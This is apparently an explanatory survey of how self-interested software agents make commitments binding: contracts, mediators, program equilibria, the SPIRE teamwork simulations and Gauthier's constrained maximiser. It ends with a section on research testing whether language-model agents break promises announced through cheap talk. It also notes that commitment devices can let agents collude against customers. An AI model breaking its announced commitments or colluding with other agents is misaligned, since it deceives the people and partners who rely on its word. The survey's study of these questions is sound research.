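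Singh's 1999 paper partly solves this problem by allowing a named group to act as an agent and keep its identity while its members change. The bookselling firm can then be the debtor instead of the program that made the offer, and it still owes Alice her book after it replaces the program. This works only if the marketplace knows which firm is responsible for each program and the firm is harder to replace than its software.

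## Making agreements binding through contracts and mediators

If a marketplace fines sellers after they break a promise, breaking promises may still be profitable. Game theorists instead look for an arrangement, set up before anyone acts, that makes keeping the agreement every agent's best choice without changing the agents' motives.

Tewolde and colleagues consider only arrangements that leave agents free to act as they could before and that add no outside rewards, such as payments to everyone for cooperating. Cheap talk meets both conditions but leaves defection as the dominant strategy. So does a binding commitment by only one agent, because its partner is then certain to get a payoff of 3 by defecting.

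### Two devices for the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 1.5. The payoffs become:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
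| **First agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 by cooperating but only 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is now dominant. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, since defecting in the original game gains an agent one unit whatever its partner does. If either agent refuses to sign, they play the original game and get 1 each.

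A mediator works without payments. It publishes its rule in advance, and each agent then chooses whether to act for itself or delegate its decision to the mediator. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for the delegating agent if only one does. The table gives the first agent's payoffs.

| First agent | Second cooperates | Second defects | Second delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
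| Cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is weakly dominant because it is never worse than defecting and is better when the other agent also delegates. This incentive is weaker than the contract's because an agent that expects its partner to defect loses nothing by defecting too, whereas under the signed contract it would lose half a unit.

But agents cannot always compensate one another. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that one agent is emotionally attached to and that is worth less to anyone else. A mediator only requires each agent to prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, so it could serve warehouse robots, whose motivations for tidiness and vitality have no price.

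### Programs that read one another

Agents don't need a mediator if each can make its choice depend on the other's commitment. In a method Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each player submits a computer program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an action.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) illustrates program equilibrium with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits a program with different text, CliqueBot defects against it and that player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair forms a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its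 payoff.

Programs that cooperate only if their opponent's text matches their own are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The paper uses a result about formal proofs to show that programs of this kind can cooperate without being identical, even with limited computing power.

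Another program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The chance of cooperating outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. With ε = 0.1, the chain of simulations ends after ten programs on average, and every program in the chain then cooperates. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

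This method works even if nobody can tell from a program's text what it will do. But each player still needs assurance that the program it examined or simulated is the one that will act.

### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extended the idea from programs to any device that commits a player, such as a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement. In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, as delegating to the mediator was, although each spouse now has a separate representative.

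Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each player's commitment device respond to the other player's device rather than to the resulting action. In the shop example, each advertisement must therefore determine one price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

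"A Commitment Folk Theorem" proves that, for any two-player game, there is a set of voluntary commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. Voluntary means that a player can still play the original game without committing to anything, and that the other player's device cannot see which action that player has chosen.

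Some of these payoffs require a lottery. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way, while a lone fighter gets 10 and the other player 0. They can average 5 each only if exactly one of them fights and chance decides which. If each player randomised separately, they would sometimes both fight or both give way, and they could average at most 3.125 each with equal payoffs. The devices therefore run a joint lottery that neither player can bias.

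Kalai and colleagues present the theorem as a description of what is mathematically possible, and acknowledge that their devices may not be natural in real life. The possible outcomes include poor ones, such as 2 each in the fighting game. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, who can make what they reveal depend on the other player's device. In some of its examples, conditional revelation lets players reach an efficient result that they can't reach with unconditional revelation.

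### One theorem for four mechanisms

A theorem by Tewolde and colleagues covers contracts, mediators, and two older ways of supporting cooperation, repeated play and reputation. It applies to any game that has an equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. Contracts and mediators can each sustain the payoffs of the better outcome. Repeated play and reputation can too, if the chance of another round is high enough.

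The outcome is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that no agent gains by deviating at any point, even after another agent has deviated. Threats of punishment are therefore credible. In every part of the proof, agents follow the strategies that lead to the better outcome and switch to the bad equilibrium if anyone deviates.

For repetition, let δ be the probability that another round follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate each expect

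2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, so it expects 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more.

In the reputation mechanism, agents change partners every round, and each starts with a good label. An agent gets a bad label only if it defects against a partner with a good label. Agents cooperate when both labels are good and otherwise defect. To work out a partner's label, an agent needs to know whether the partner's past defections were against agents with good or bad labels. The theorem therefore requires a full record, including the histories of past partners and of their partners. If agents see only their current partner's own history, the proof gives a weaker equilibrium, in which the threatened punishment need not be credible.

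With mediators and contracts, the agents also choose the terms. Each agent proposes a mediator or contract, all agents vote, and the winner goes forward. In the proof, all agents propose and approve only the intended one, and they play the bad equilibrium if another wins. Under the intended contract, each agent that complies collects *M* from every other agent, which is more than any agent could gain by deviating. If all agents comply, the payments cancel out.

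The theorem shows that agents can cooperate under each mechanism, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. An agent gains nothing by signing a contract if its partner rejects every contract and defects. Delegating doesn't help either if the partner refuses to delegate and defects, because the agent gets a payoff of 1 either way. Agents that expect each other to defect can therefore keep defecting.

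### Contracts between learning agents

Some rules for making contracts remove the bad equilibrium. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) studied selfish agents that learn from rewards over many steps of a game. Before play, the agents may agree to binding transfers of reward under stated conditions. If every agent can observe the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, all subgame perfect equilibria maximise the agents' total reward.

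A single agent proposes the contract and keeps nearly everything above what its partner would get without one. The proposer therefore wants the total payoff to be as large as possible, but the split can be unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other agent gets 1 without a contract, so it accepts anything better. The proposer can offer a contract with a heavy fine for defecting and a payment of 0.9 to itself when both cooperate. The proposer then gets 2.9 and its partner 1.1. The 1.5 contract divided the same total equally, but nothing in the theorem implies that a selfish proposer would offer it.

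Learning agents may at first reject a good contract because they have not yet learned how to act under it. Haupt and colleagues therefore had agents practise under many contracts before learning which to propose or accept.

They tested this training in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and shared-resource management. The transfers were binding, so the tests do not cover agents that sign a contract and then fail to pay.

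### Promises that each agent writes alone

Both agents had to sign the 1.5 contract. If each agent can instead promise payments without the other's consent, cooperation can fail even though the promises are binding.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, give an example with two agents that can each contribute to a shared good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each agent, and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, it gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0.

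Suppose each agent promises to pay its partner 2 if the partner contributes. If its partner contributes, an agent then gets 2 whether or not it contributes itself. If its partner does not contribute, it gets −1 + 2 = 1 by contributing and 0 otherwise. Contributing is now weakly dominant, which seems to solve the problem.

But the first agent can do better by replacing its offer of 2 with a promise to give the second agent 1.1 for every contribution that either of them makes. The second agent's promise stays in place.

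| | Second agent contributes | Second agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **First agent does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first agent now does better by not contributing, whatever the second does. The second agent then gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes. By making its own contribution expensive, the first agent has raised its payoff from 2 to 2.9, while their combined payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.

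Jackson and Wilkie generalise this using an agent's solo payoff, which is what it could secure if it were the only one able to make promises. They proved that when two agents make definite rather than random promises, any equilibrium must give each agent at least its solo payoff. Here the solo payoff is 3 for each agent, and no outcome gives both of them 3. Another of their games has an efficient equilibrium that disappears when the agents can make promises.

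This result does not count against contracts that need both signatures, because neither agent can rewrite its half alone. But it shows that a designer must decide who may propose terms and whose consent those terms require. Jackson and Wilkie expected that where private promises fail, institutions would emerge, such as limits on the contracts agents may write, agents that hold bonds, and binding decisions by third parties.

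### Events that the terms do not cover

Jackson and Wilkie's agents face no unforeseen events, and anybody can observe their actions. Actual agreements often lack both advantages.

Suppose that after both agents sign the 1.5 contract, an outside offer raises one agent's payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 4. That agent gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it defects and pays the 1.5. Its partner gets 1.5 instead of 2. The payment now works like an exit penalty, because the contract deters defection only when the gain from defecting is no larger than its author allowed for.

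With a mediator, the commitment still binds the agent in this case, because it has already handed over its decision. This can do harm when something goes wrong. If a robot delegates control of a lift to a mediator whose rule does not cover low batteries, the robot will keep lifting until it runs out of power. A designer can add a clause for low batteries, but must also anticipate other exceptions.

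Contracts that dictate actions are especially hard to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that an agent would have to say which contracts it would accept for every combination of actions in every state. The paper proposes agreements that only transfer rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent could give the other a fixed share of its reward. If that share is above one third, cooperating is the dominant strategy, because a lone defector keeps less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation, and its partner receives more than the 1 it would get by defecting too.

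Such an agreement doesn't require a record of who did what, but somebody has to measure each agent's payoff. Owners can measure income from deliveries, but they can hardly measure how far a robot's tidiness motivation is satisfied, and the agent could understate this to pay less.

### Actions that nobody can verify

If payments depend on conduct, someone must find out what each agent did. Suppose an inspector catches a defector with probability *q* and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability *f*. With a payment of *t*, defecting still gains an agent 1, but it adds *t*(*q* − *f*) to the agent's expected payments. The contract therefore works only if

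*t*(*q* − *f*) > 1

If an inspector catches 80% of defectors and wrongly accuses 20% of cooperators, the payment must exceed 1.67, so the contract's payment of 1.5 would be too small. A larger payment can make up for poor inspection, but it also costs a wrongly accused agent more. If the inspector accuses cooperators as often as defectors, no payment is large enough.

A mediator removes the need to inspect what agents do by acting for them. This works well in an auction, where a program can submit bids for both sides. For a physical job, the mediator needs control of the robots, and it still cannot tell whether an owner sent one with a faulty gripper.

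### Who enforces the agreement

Jackson and Wilkie mention reputation, bonds held by third parties and courts as ways to make promises binding, but model none of them. All three have the limits described earlier for exit penalties.

A mediator needs less enforcement against the agents than a contract does, but the agents have to trust it to follow its published rule. If one agent's owner runs the mediator, the owner has a reason to cheat. The owner can wait until both agents have delegated, then have the mediator cooperate for the rival and defect for the owner's agent, which gets a payoff of 3. A mediator therefore needs an independent operator, or a way for both sides to check that it runs the published rule.

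Effective enforcement can also hurt people outside the agreement. Kalai and colleagues note that when sellers promise to match any competitor's price, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for all of them. Customers then pay more, even though every seller keeps its commitment. Tewolde and colleagues likewise warn that devices that help agents cooperate can also help them collude.

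### What signing does to autonomy

An agent that signs a payment contract can still do anything it could do before, though some actions now cost more. An agent that delegates to a mediator gives up the decision itself. In both cases, the agent agrees based on its motives at the time, which may change before the action is taken. An agent under contract can still act on its new motives if they outweigh the payment, but new motives don't affect what a mediator does unless the published rule provides for them or the agent can withdraw in time.

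The freedom to refuse may also protect a player less than it seems to. Kalai and colleagues guarantee that a player can decline to commit, but the other player's device can punish it for refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the refuser loses nothing from this, because it would have got 1 anyway. In other games, punishment can leave it worse off than if no commitment devices existed, so it may sign terms that it would never have proposed.

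## How firmly should a self-interested agent keep a commitment?

The five approaches differ on how readily an agent should leave a plan when it would prefer to. Joint persistent goals let it leave only under a few conditions, while leveled commitment contracts let it leave at any time for a price. Researchers have compared firm and loose commitment by simulating agents that differ in how easily they drop their plans and measuring what they earn for themselves and for their group.

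### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) is an early comparison of bold and cautious agents, each working alone. It used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear, and the agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

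Suppose a hole is ten moves away and reconsidering once takes as long as one move. The bold agent arrives after 10 units of time and the cautious agent after about 20. But if the hole vanishes after the third move, the cautious agent notices at once, while the bold one makes seven more moves to reach an empty square.

Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent their time checking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they abandoned hopeless plans and took new opportunities.

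So even an agent that owes others nothing has a reason to keep to its plans for a while. When a lone agent changes its plans, nobody else loses anything, but in a team, a commitment firm enough for one agent may not be firm enough for the others.

### A team with tempting offers

Researchers at Harvard and Bar-Ilan universities studied this conflict with a simulation called SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments). *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) reports the first experiments. In these experiments, twelve agents maintain a computer system for 52 weeks. A central scheduler assigns them 400 tasks a week, 10 in each of 40 time slots. Each task is worth between 5 and 100 to the agent that does it.

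The simulation then makes 250 to 350 outside offers a week to agents chosen at random. Each offer is worth between 100 and 195 and clashes with one of the agent's tasks, so accepting it means defaulting. If a teammate is free at that time, it does the task and collects the pay. Otherwise the task goes undone.

The team loses about 109 with every default, which represents the effort of finding a replacement. If no other agent is free, it loses another four times the value of the task. All twelve agents share these losses equally. The table shows what happens when an agent drops a task worth 50 for an offer worth 150, ignoring any effect on later weeks.

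| | Replacement available | No replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the defaulting agent | +91 | +74 |
| Change for the other eleven combined | −50 | −283 |
| Change for all twelve | +41 | −209 |

The agent gains by defaulting in both cases, but the twelve together gain only if somebody can take over the task. With a replacement, almost any outside offer raises the total. Without one, the total can rise only if the task is worth 15 or less. A team would therefore miss worthwhile offers if its members never defaulted, but would ruin itself if they always did.

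When defaulting had no later consequences, agents accepted over 90% of outside offers. The team's net income from tasks was about −2.7, on a scale where 1 means the team completed every assigned task. The average agent also lost money, even counting its outside earnings, because each agent had accounted for its share of the cost of its own defaults but not of other agents' defaults.

### Ranking agents by their record

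SPIRE's researchers call a rule that rewards or punishes agents for their conduct in a team a social-commitment policy. Their first policy gives the best tasks to the agents with the best records. At the end of each week *w*, the scheduler updates each agent's score *s*:

*s*(*w* + 1) = 0.5 *s*(*w*) − *d* − 5*D*

Here *d* is the number of times the agent defaulted that week with a replacement available, and *D* is the number of times it defaulted without one. Every agent starts at 0.

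Suppose an agent defaults once in the first week, when nobody can replace it, and never again. Its score is −5 after the first week, −2.5 after the second and −1.25 after the third. A teammate whose only default comes in the third week, when a replacement is available, scores −1 and ranks higher, because the first agent's default was more harmful and two weeks of good conduct have not fully made up for it.

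The highest-ranked agent gets the *N* most valuable tasks, the next agent gets the next *N*, and so on. The scheduler hands out the remaining tasks at random. With *N* = 10 and about 20 tasks of each value, the top two agents each get ten tasks worth 100 each and the bottom two each get ten worth 75 each, a difference of about 250 a week.

Sullivan and colleagues found that defaults fell drastically as they raised *N* from 0 to 20. When *N* was 10 or more, agents earned slightly more than they would have by doing every assigned task. Strengthening the policy further made little difference to individual incomes, because agents' savings in shared costs were offset by lower outside earnings.

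The policy also worked less well when the researchers scheduled more tasks in each time slot, as agents then accepted a larger share of the offers. This was a surprise, as they had expected fewer defaults because replacements would be scarcer and defaults more costly. With 4 tasks per slot, there are only about 8 tasks of each value, so the ranked tasks run from 100 down to about 30, and the top agent earns roughly 680 a week more than the bottom one. With 10 tasks per slot, the difference is only 250, so the punishment for defaulting is smaller. The trend reversed only at 12 tasks per slot, when every agent was busy and no replacement was ever available.

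### Discounting their pay

An agent's rank depends on what its teammates do, so the agent cannot easily predict what a default will cost it. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002), in *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, therefore compared ranking with a second policy. The scheduler assigns all tasks at random, but reduces an agent's pay for ten of them each week according to its record. The agent's score *x* halves every week, as before, but now defaults raise it, by 1 with a replacement and by 1.1 without. The agent receives this fraction of the normal pay:

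1.04 / (1 + *e*^((*x* − 5)/1.5))

| Score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of normal pay | 100% | 97% | 82% | 52% | 22% | 7% | 4% |

A further factor, usually between 0.8 and 1, lowers this pay when the whole group has a poor record. Under this curve, a mostly reliable agent loses little pay if it defaults occasionally. An agent with a very bad record also has little more to lose, since going from 9 to 10 lowers its pay by only 3% of the normal amount.

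In teams of 60 agents, the discounting policy led to fewer defaults and higher task income for the group, but individual agents earned somewhat less than under ranking. Part of this difference arose because the simulation discarded the pay it deducted.

Discounting also coped better with temptation. The table shows how often an agent received an offer when nobody could replace it.

| Outside offers, as a share of tasks | Ranking | Discounting |
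|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 0.91% | 0.94% |
| 30% | 5.15% | 1.98% |
| 50% | 25.45% | 3.79% |
| 75% | 47.81% | 5.56% |

Under ranking, frequent defaults used up the spare agents. Average individual income rose as offers went from 10% to 30% of tasks, then fell at 50% and 75%. Under discounting, the punishment depends on how many times an agent defaults, so agents accepted a smaller share of offers as offers became more common, and average individual income rose slightly over the whole range.

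### How much the future counts

Both policies work through future income, so their effect depends on how much an agent values it. A SPIRE agent estimates how much a default would reduce its income next week, *F*, and extends the estimate to later weeks using a factor δ between 0 and 1. A lower δ means that the agent is less certain about its forecast. If the team has no known end date, the expected loss is:

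δ*F* + δ²*F* + δ³*F* + … = *F* × δ/(1 − δ)

In the example above, an agent with no replacement gained 74 by defaulting. If it expects to lose 50 every week from next week on as a result, a δ of 0.8 gives a total discounted loss of 200, so it keeps the commitment. With a δ of 0.4, the total is only about 33, so it defaults.

In the first experiments, raising δ from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced defaults and increased both individual and group income, but more patience did not always help. *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, 2000) tested agents with a δ of 0.95, which multiplies next week's loss by 19 instead of 4. These agents rarely defaulted, but they earned less than agents with a δ of 0.8, even when each agent worked only with others of the same type, because they turned down the most valuable offers.

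The best δ also depended on the policy and the number of offers. With offers at 30% of tasks, individual income peaked at a δ of 0.85 under discounting but at 0.4 under ranking, where an agent that defaulted could usually be replaced and defaulting did not reduce pay rates.

A known end date weakens both policies, because an agent that defaults has fewer weeks left to suffer for it. With a δ of 0.8, an agent multiplies next week's loss by about 3.6 when ten weeks remain, by 0.8 when one remains, and by 0 in the last week. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, compared teams that knew they would disband after 52 weeks with teams that did not. Default rates began to diverge around week 41, and by the last week the teams with a known end date defaulted nearly three times as often. Glass and Grosz advise designers to keep agents from knowing exactly how long the group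 will last, which is hard if the agents' owners have signed a contract with a closing date.

### Giving agents a conscience

The penalties so far come from outside the agent. Glass and Grosz added an internal motive that they call social consciousness, which makes an agent value being a responsible team member. The agent keeps a private count of "brownie points". If it has a task worth *b* and an offer worth *g*, the count changes as follows:

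- If it keeps the task, it gains *g*/*b* points.
- If it defaults, it loses *b*²/*g* points.

An agent that turns down an offer of 150 to keep a task worth 50 earns 3 points, and one that accepts the offer loses about 17. It would lose 67 points for abandoning a task worth 100 for the same offer. No other agent sees the points, and the points bring in no money. To compare its options, the agent puts its income and its points on a common scale and gives the points a weight between 0 and 1.

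The team's total income, which includes outside earnings, peaked at a weight of about 0.3 and then declined, though the values just around the peak were too close to tell apart. Glass and Grosz had expected the peak to be near 1. Income from the team's own tasks did keep rising with the weight, but agents with a strong conscience refused offers that would have more than covered the harm of a default.

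This peak occurred only when the team was busy, with 10 tasks per slot for its 12 agents. With 2 tasks per slot, total income was about the same for any weight between 0.1 and 0.7, and appeared to be highest at 0. Nearly all the agents were free to step in when another defaulted, so a conscience mostly prevented defaults that would have done little damage.

Grosz and colleagues also found that the best weight for conscience depended on the agents' surroundings. Agents did best with a weight of 0.1 under ranking and with none under discounting, perhaps because under discounting they could already estimate the cost of a default accurately. A conscience seems to be most useful to agents that cannot predict how their conduct will affect their income.

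### Less responsible agents in a mixed team

These results mostly describe teams in which every agent is equally responsible. When the agents have different owners, one owner may enter an agent that defaults on its commitments more often than the others.

Sullivan and colleagues studied teams that mixed less patient agents (δ = 0.8) with more patient ones (δ = 0.95). The less patient agents fell to the bottom of the ranking and received lower-value tasks, which made outside offers even more attractive, so they defaulted more. They still earned more than their patient teammates because they kept the full value of each outside offer, while the whole team shared the losses from their defaults. Their income also rose with the proportion of patient agents in the team, who kept those shared losses low.

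A test with fewer tempting offers gave the opposite result. When offers amounted to 10% of tasks and eleven-twelfths of the team was socially conscious, the socially conscious agents earned 0.950 on average and the others 0.935. This suggested that agents might gain from exploiting responsible teammates only when offers were plentiful.

Grosz and colleagues tested this idea with offers at 30% of tasks and found it was wrong. They first worked out which settings gave a uniform team the highest individual income, then added slightly less responsible agents. The less responsible agents earned more under both policies. In the earlier test, the responsible agents had done better because their settings, chosen for when offers were common, happened to work well when they were rare.

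The advantage was small, however, and a team of only less responsible agents did worse than a team of responsible ones. Grosz and colleagues compare this with an epsilon-equilibrium, where no agent can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing its behaviour. They conclude that designers have little incentive to build less responsible agents. This is reassuring if a designer has to make an effort to find a better setting, but less so if agents adjust their own settings, since even a small gain can then lead them towards defaulting.

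### Agents that learn when to default

Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002), in *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, tested agents of this kind in a simpler version of SPIRE. Each agent receives a task and an outside offer in every round. A default lowers the agent's own reputation and that of its group, and both affect future pay. Das and colleagues proved that an agent looking one step ahead should default when the offer exceeds the task by more than a fixed cutoff:

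*v* = β(1 − γ) × δ/(1 − δ)

Here β is the effect of the agent's own reputation on its payoff, and γ is the share of its old reputation that carries over to the next round. A default reduces the next round's payoff by β(1 − γ), and the last term adds up the loss over later rounds. For example, if β and γ are both 0.5 and δ is 0.8, the cutoff is 1.

The formula leaves out the damage to the group's reputation, which lowers everyone's income. In uniform groups, individual income was highest at a cutoff of about 2, below the cutoff that maximised income from group tasks. In mixed groups, agents with a cutoff of 1 always earned more than teammates with a cutoff of 4.5, although both types earned more when the group contained more agents with the 4.5 cutoff.

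Das and colleagues then let agents learn their cutoffs from experience. A single learner among nine agents with a fixed cutoff of 2 earned 2.25 per round, almost the best possible result, by defaulting on 81% of its opportunities. When all ten agents learned, they defaulted on about 87% of opportunities and earned 1.98 each. Learning had therefore brought them no benefit over a group whose members accepted every offer better than their task and earned 1.99.

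The researchers attribute this mainly to noisy estimates, because each learner was trying to measure the effect of its own defaults while nine others kept changing their behaviour. Two learners on their own did better, earning 2.14 each and defaulting on 69% of opportunities. But better estimates alone would not remove the conflict. When nine agents used a cutoff of 3, the tenth earned more with a cutoff of 0 than with any other cutoff tested.

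As a remedy, Das and colleagues suggest replacing individual reputations with a fee of 2 for every default. Each agent would then behave roughly as if its cutoff were 2, whether or not it cared about the group. The fee works like a leveled commitment penalty that is the same for everyone, and whoever sets it has to know the cost of a default.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested agent can have a reason to keep agreements even if nobody will punish it for breaking them. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser takes whatever option is best for it at each choice, so it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with partners it expects to keep theirs, and defects against the rest.

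If agents could read one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and get 2 each in the prisoner's dilemma above, while straightforward maximisers would get 1. Gauthier assumed only that agents are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes.

His condition uses three quantities. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that one of them fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser and is exploited. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the expected results are:

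- constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*

Both start from the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. The constrained maximiser gains 1 when it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1 when it is exploited. The straightforward maximiser gains 2 whenever it exploits somebody. The constrained disposition therefore pays better when

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

If half the population is constrained, recognition (probability *p*) must be more than three times as likely as exploitation (probability *q*) for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, a constrained maximiser has an expected payoff of 1.3 and a straightforward maximiser 1.2. If *q* rises to 0.3, the payoffs become 1.25 and 1.3, so the straightforward maximiser does better. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, *p* must be more than eleven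 times *q*.

This helps to explain why less responsible agents prospered in SPIRE. A SPIRE agent cannot cooperate only with responsible teammates, because everyone shares the loss from every default. If an agent cannot treat partners differently, *p* equals *q*, and the condition fails however many constrained maximisers there are. The comparison is loose, since SPIRE's payoffs are not those of a prisoner's dilemma, but both the condition and the SPIRE results suggest that choosing partners is one way for an agent to benefit from firmness.

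In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, acquiring the disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility an agent can in practice attain with others who share it. Second, once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is also rational.

The main objection is to the second step. Once the disposition has secured the partner's cooperation, defecting would bring the agent 3 instead of 2. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition to act irrationally, so the value of a disposition doesn't prove that each act it produces is rational. If so, a self-interested agent that could still choose freely would defect at this point, and partners who foresaw this would not trust it.

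A designer can avoid this difficulty by writing the disposition into a program that cannot revise it when it is time to act. The program then keeps the agreement whether or not doing so counts as rational. Other agents still face the problem of recognising such a program, since a rival can write one that imitates a constrained maximiser until defecting is to its advantage.

Gauthier's argument also covers only part of the problem of changing motives. He argues that an agent should resist the temptation to exploit an agreement that still benefits both sides. But if a warehouse robot's battery has run so low that the robot would now rather have no agreement, the agreement no longer benefits both sides, and a constrained maximiser may leave as readily as a straightforward one.

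### What depends on the simulated payoffs

SPIRE shows that self-interested agents can hurt themselves by defaulting freely, and that a policy affecting their future income can prevent this without forbidding defaults. The finding that a middling level of firmness is best holds only when some outside offers are worth more than the harm caused by accepting them and others are not. In the first experiments, a replaced default cost the team about 109 and offers ranged up to 195. If offers had never exceeded 109, every default would have lowered total income, and agents that never defaulted would have done best.

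The harm a default does also depends on how closely the agents' work is connected. In SPIRE, one agent completes each task in a single time slot, so a default never leaves a partner partway through a shared task. When the steps of a plan depend on one another, a default can also waste earlier work, and this greater harm would favour firmer commitments than the ones that did best in SPIRE.

SPIRE's agents always want income, and only the offers change. The experiments therefore measure how firmly an agent should keep a commitment when it gets a better-paying offer, but not when it no longer wants what the plan would bring.

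## Do language-model agents keep promises that nobody enforces?

The approaches also differ on whether to rely on an agent's promises when breaking them carries no penalty. Teams built on joint intentions depend on such promises, because teammates act on messages that nobody checks. Designers of contracts and mediators put little trust in them, so they change the agents' payoffs or take over the decision. Researchers can test whether language-model agents keep such promises by comparing the plans the agents announce in ordinary language with what they do.

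### When free messages can carry information

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) summarise the economic theory of cheap talk in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Agents can always settle into ignoring cheap talk, but it can be informative if their interests are close enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent wants its partner to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. An honest agent and a cheat therefore both announce cooperation, and the partner learns nothing from the announcement.

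A game called weakest link gives the opposite result. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If everyone announces 5 and expects the others to keep their word, an agent gets 15 − 10 = 5 by keeping its own and at most 12 − 8 = 4 by doing less. The announcement does not itself change the payoffs, but nobody has a reason to break it.

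Lorè and colleagues tested four small models in four repeated two-player games, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, and two of the models mostly alternated between cooperating and defecting. With messages, agents changed their action only 18.9% of the time. Pairs also earned more and cooperated more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game. The free messages clearly affected these agents, but this doesn't show that the agents kept promises, because text in a model's prompt may make its choices more consistent whatever the text means.

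### Announcements that researchers assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) directly measured promise-breaking by nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players.

| Game | Choice | What each player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
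| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The value of its own dish, minus an equal share of the whole bill |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay at home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going if more do; 0 at home |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Its catch, or nothing if the group takes more than three fish per player |
| Public goods | Give 0 to 5 tokens | The tokens it keeps, plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
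| Weakest link | Effort of 0 to 5 | Three times the lowest effort, minus twice its own |

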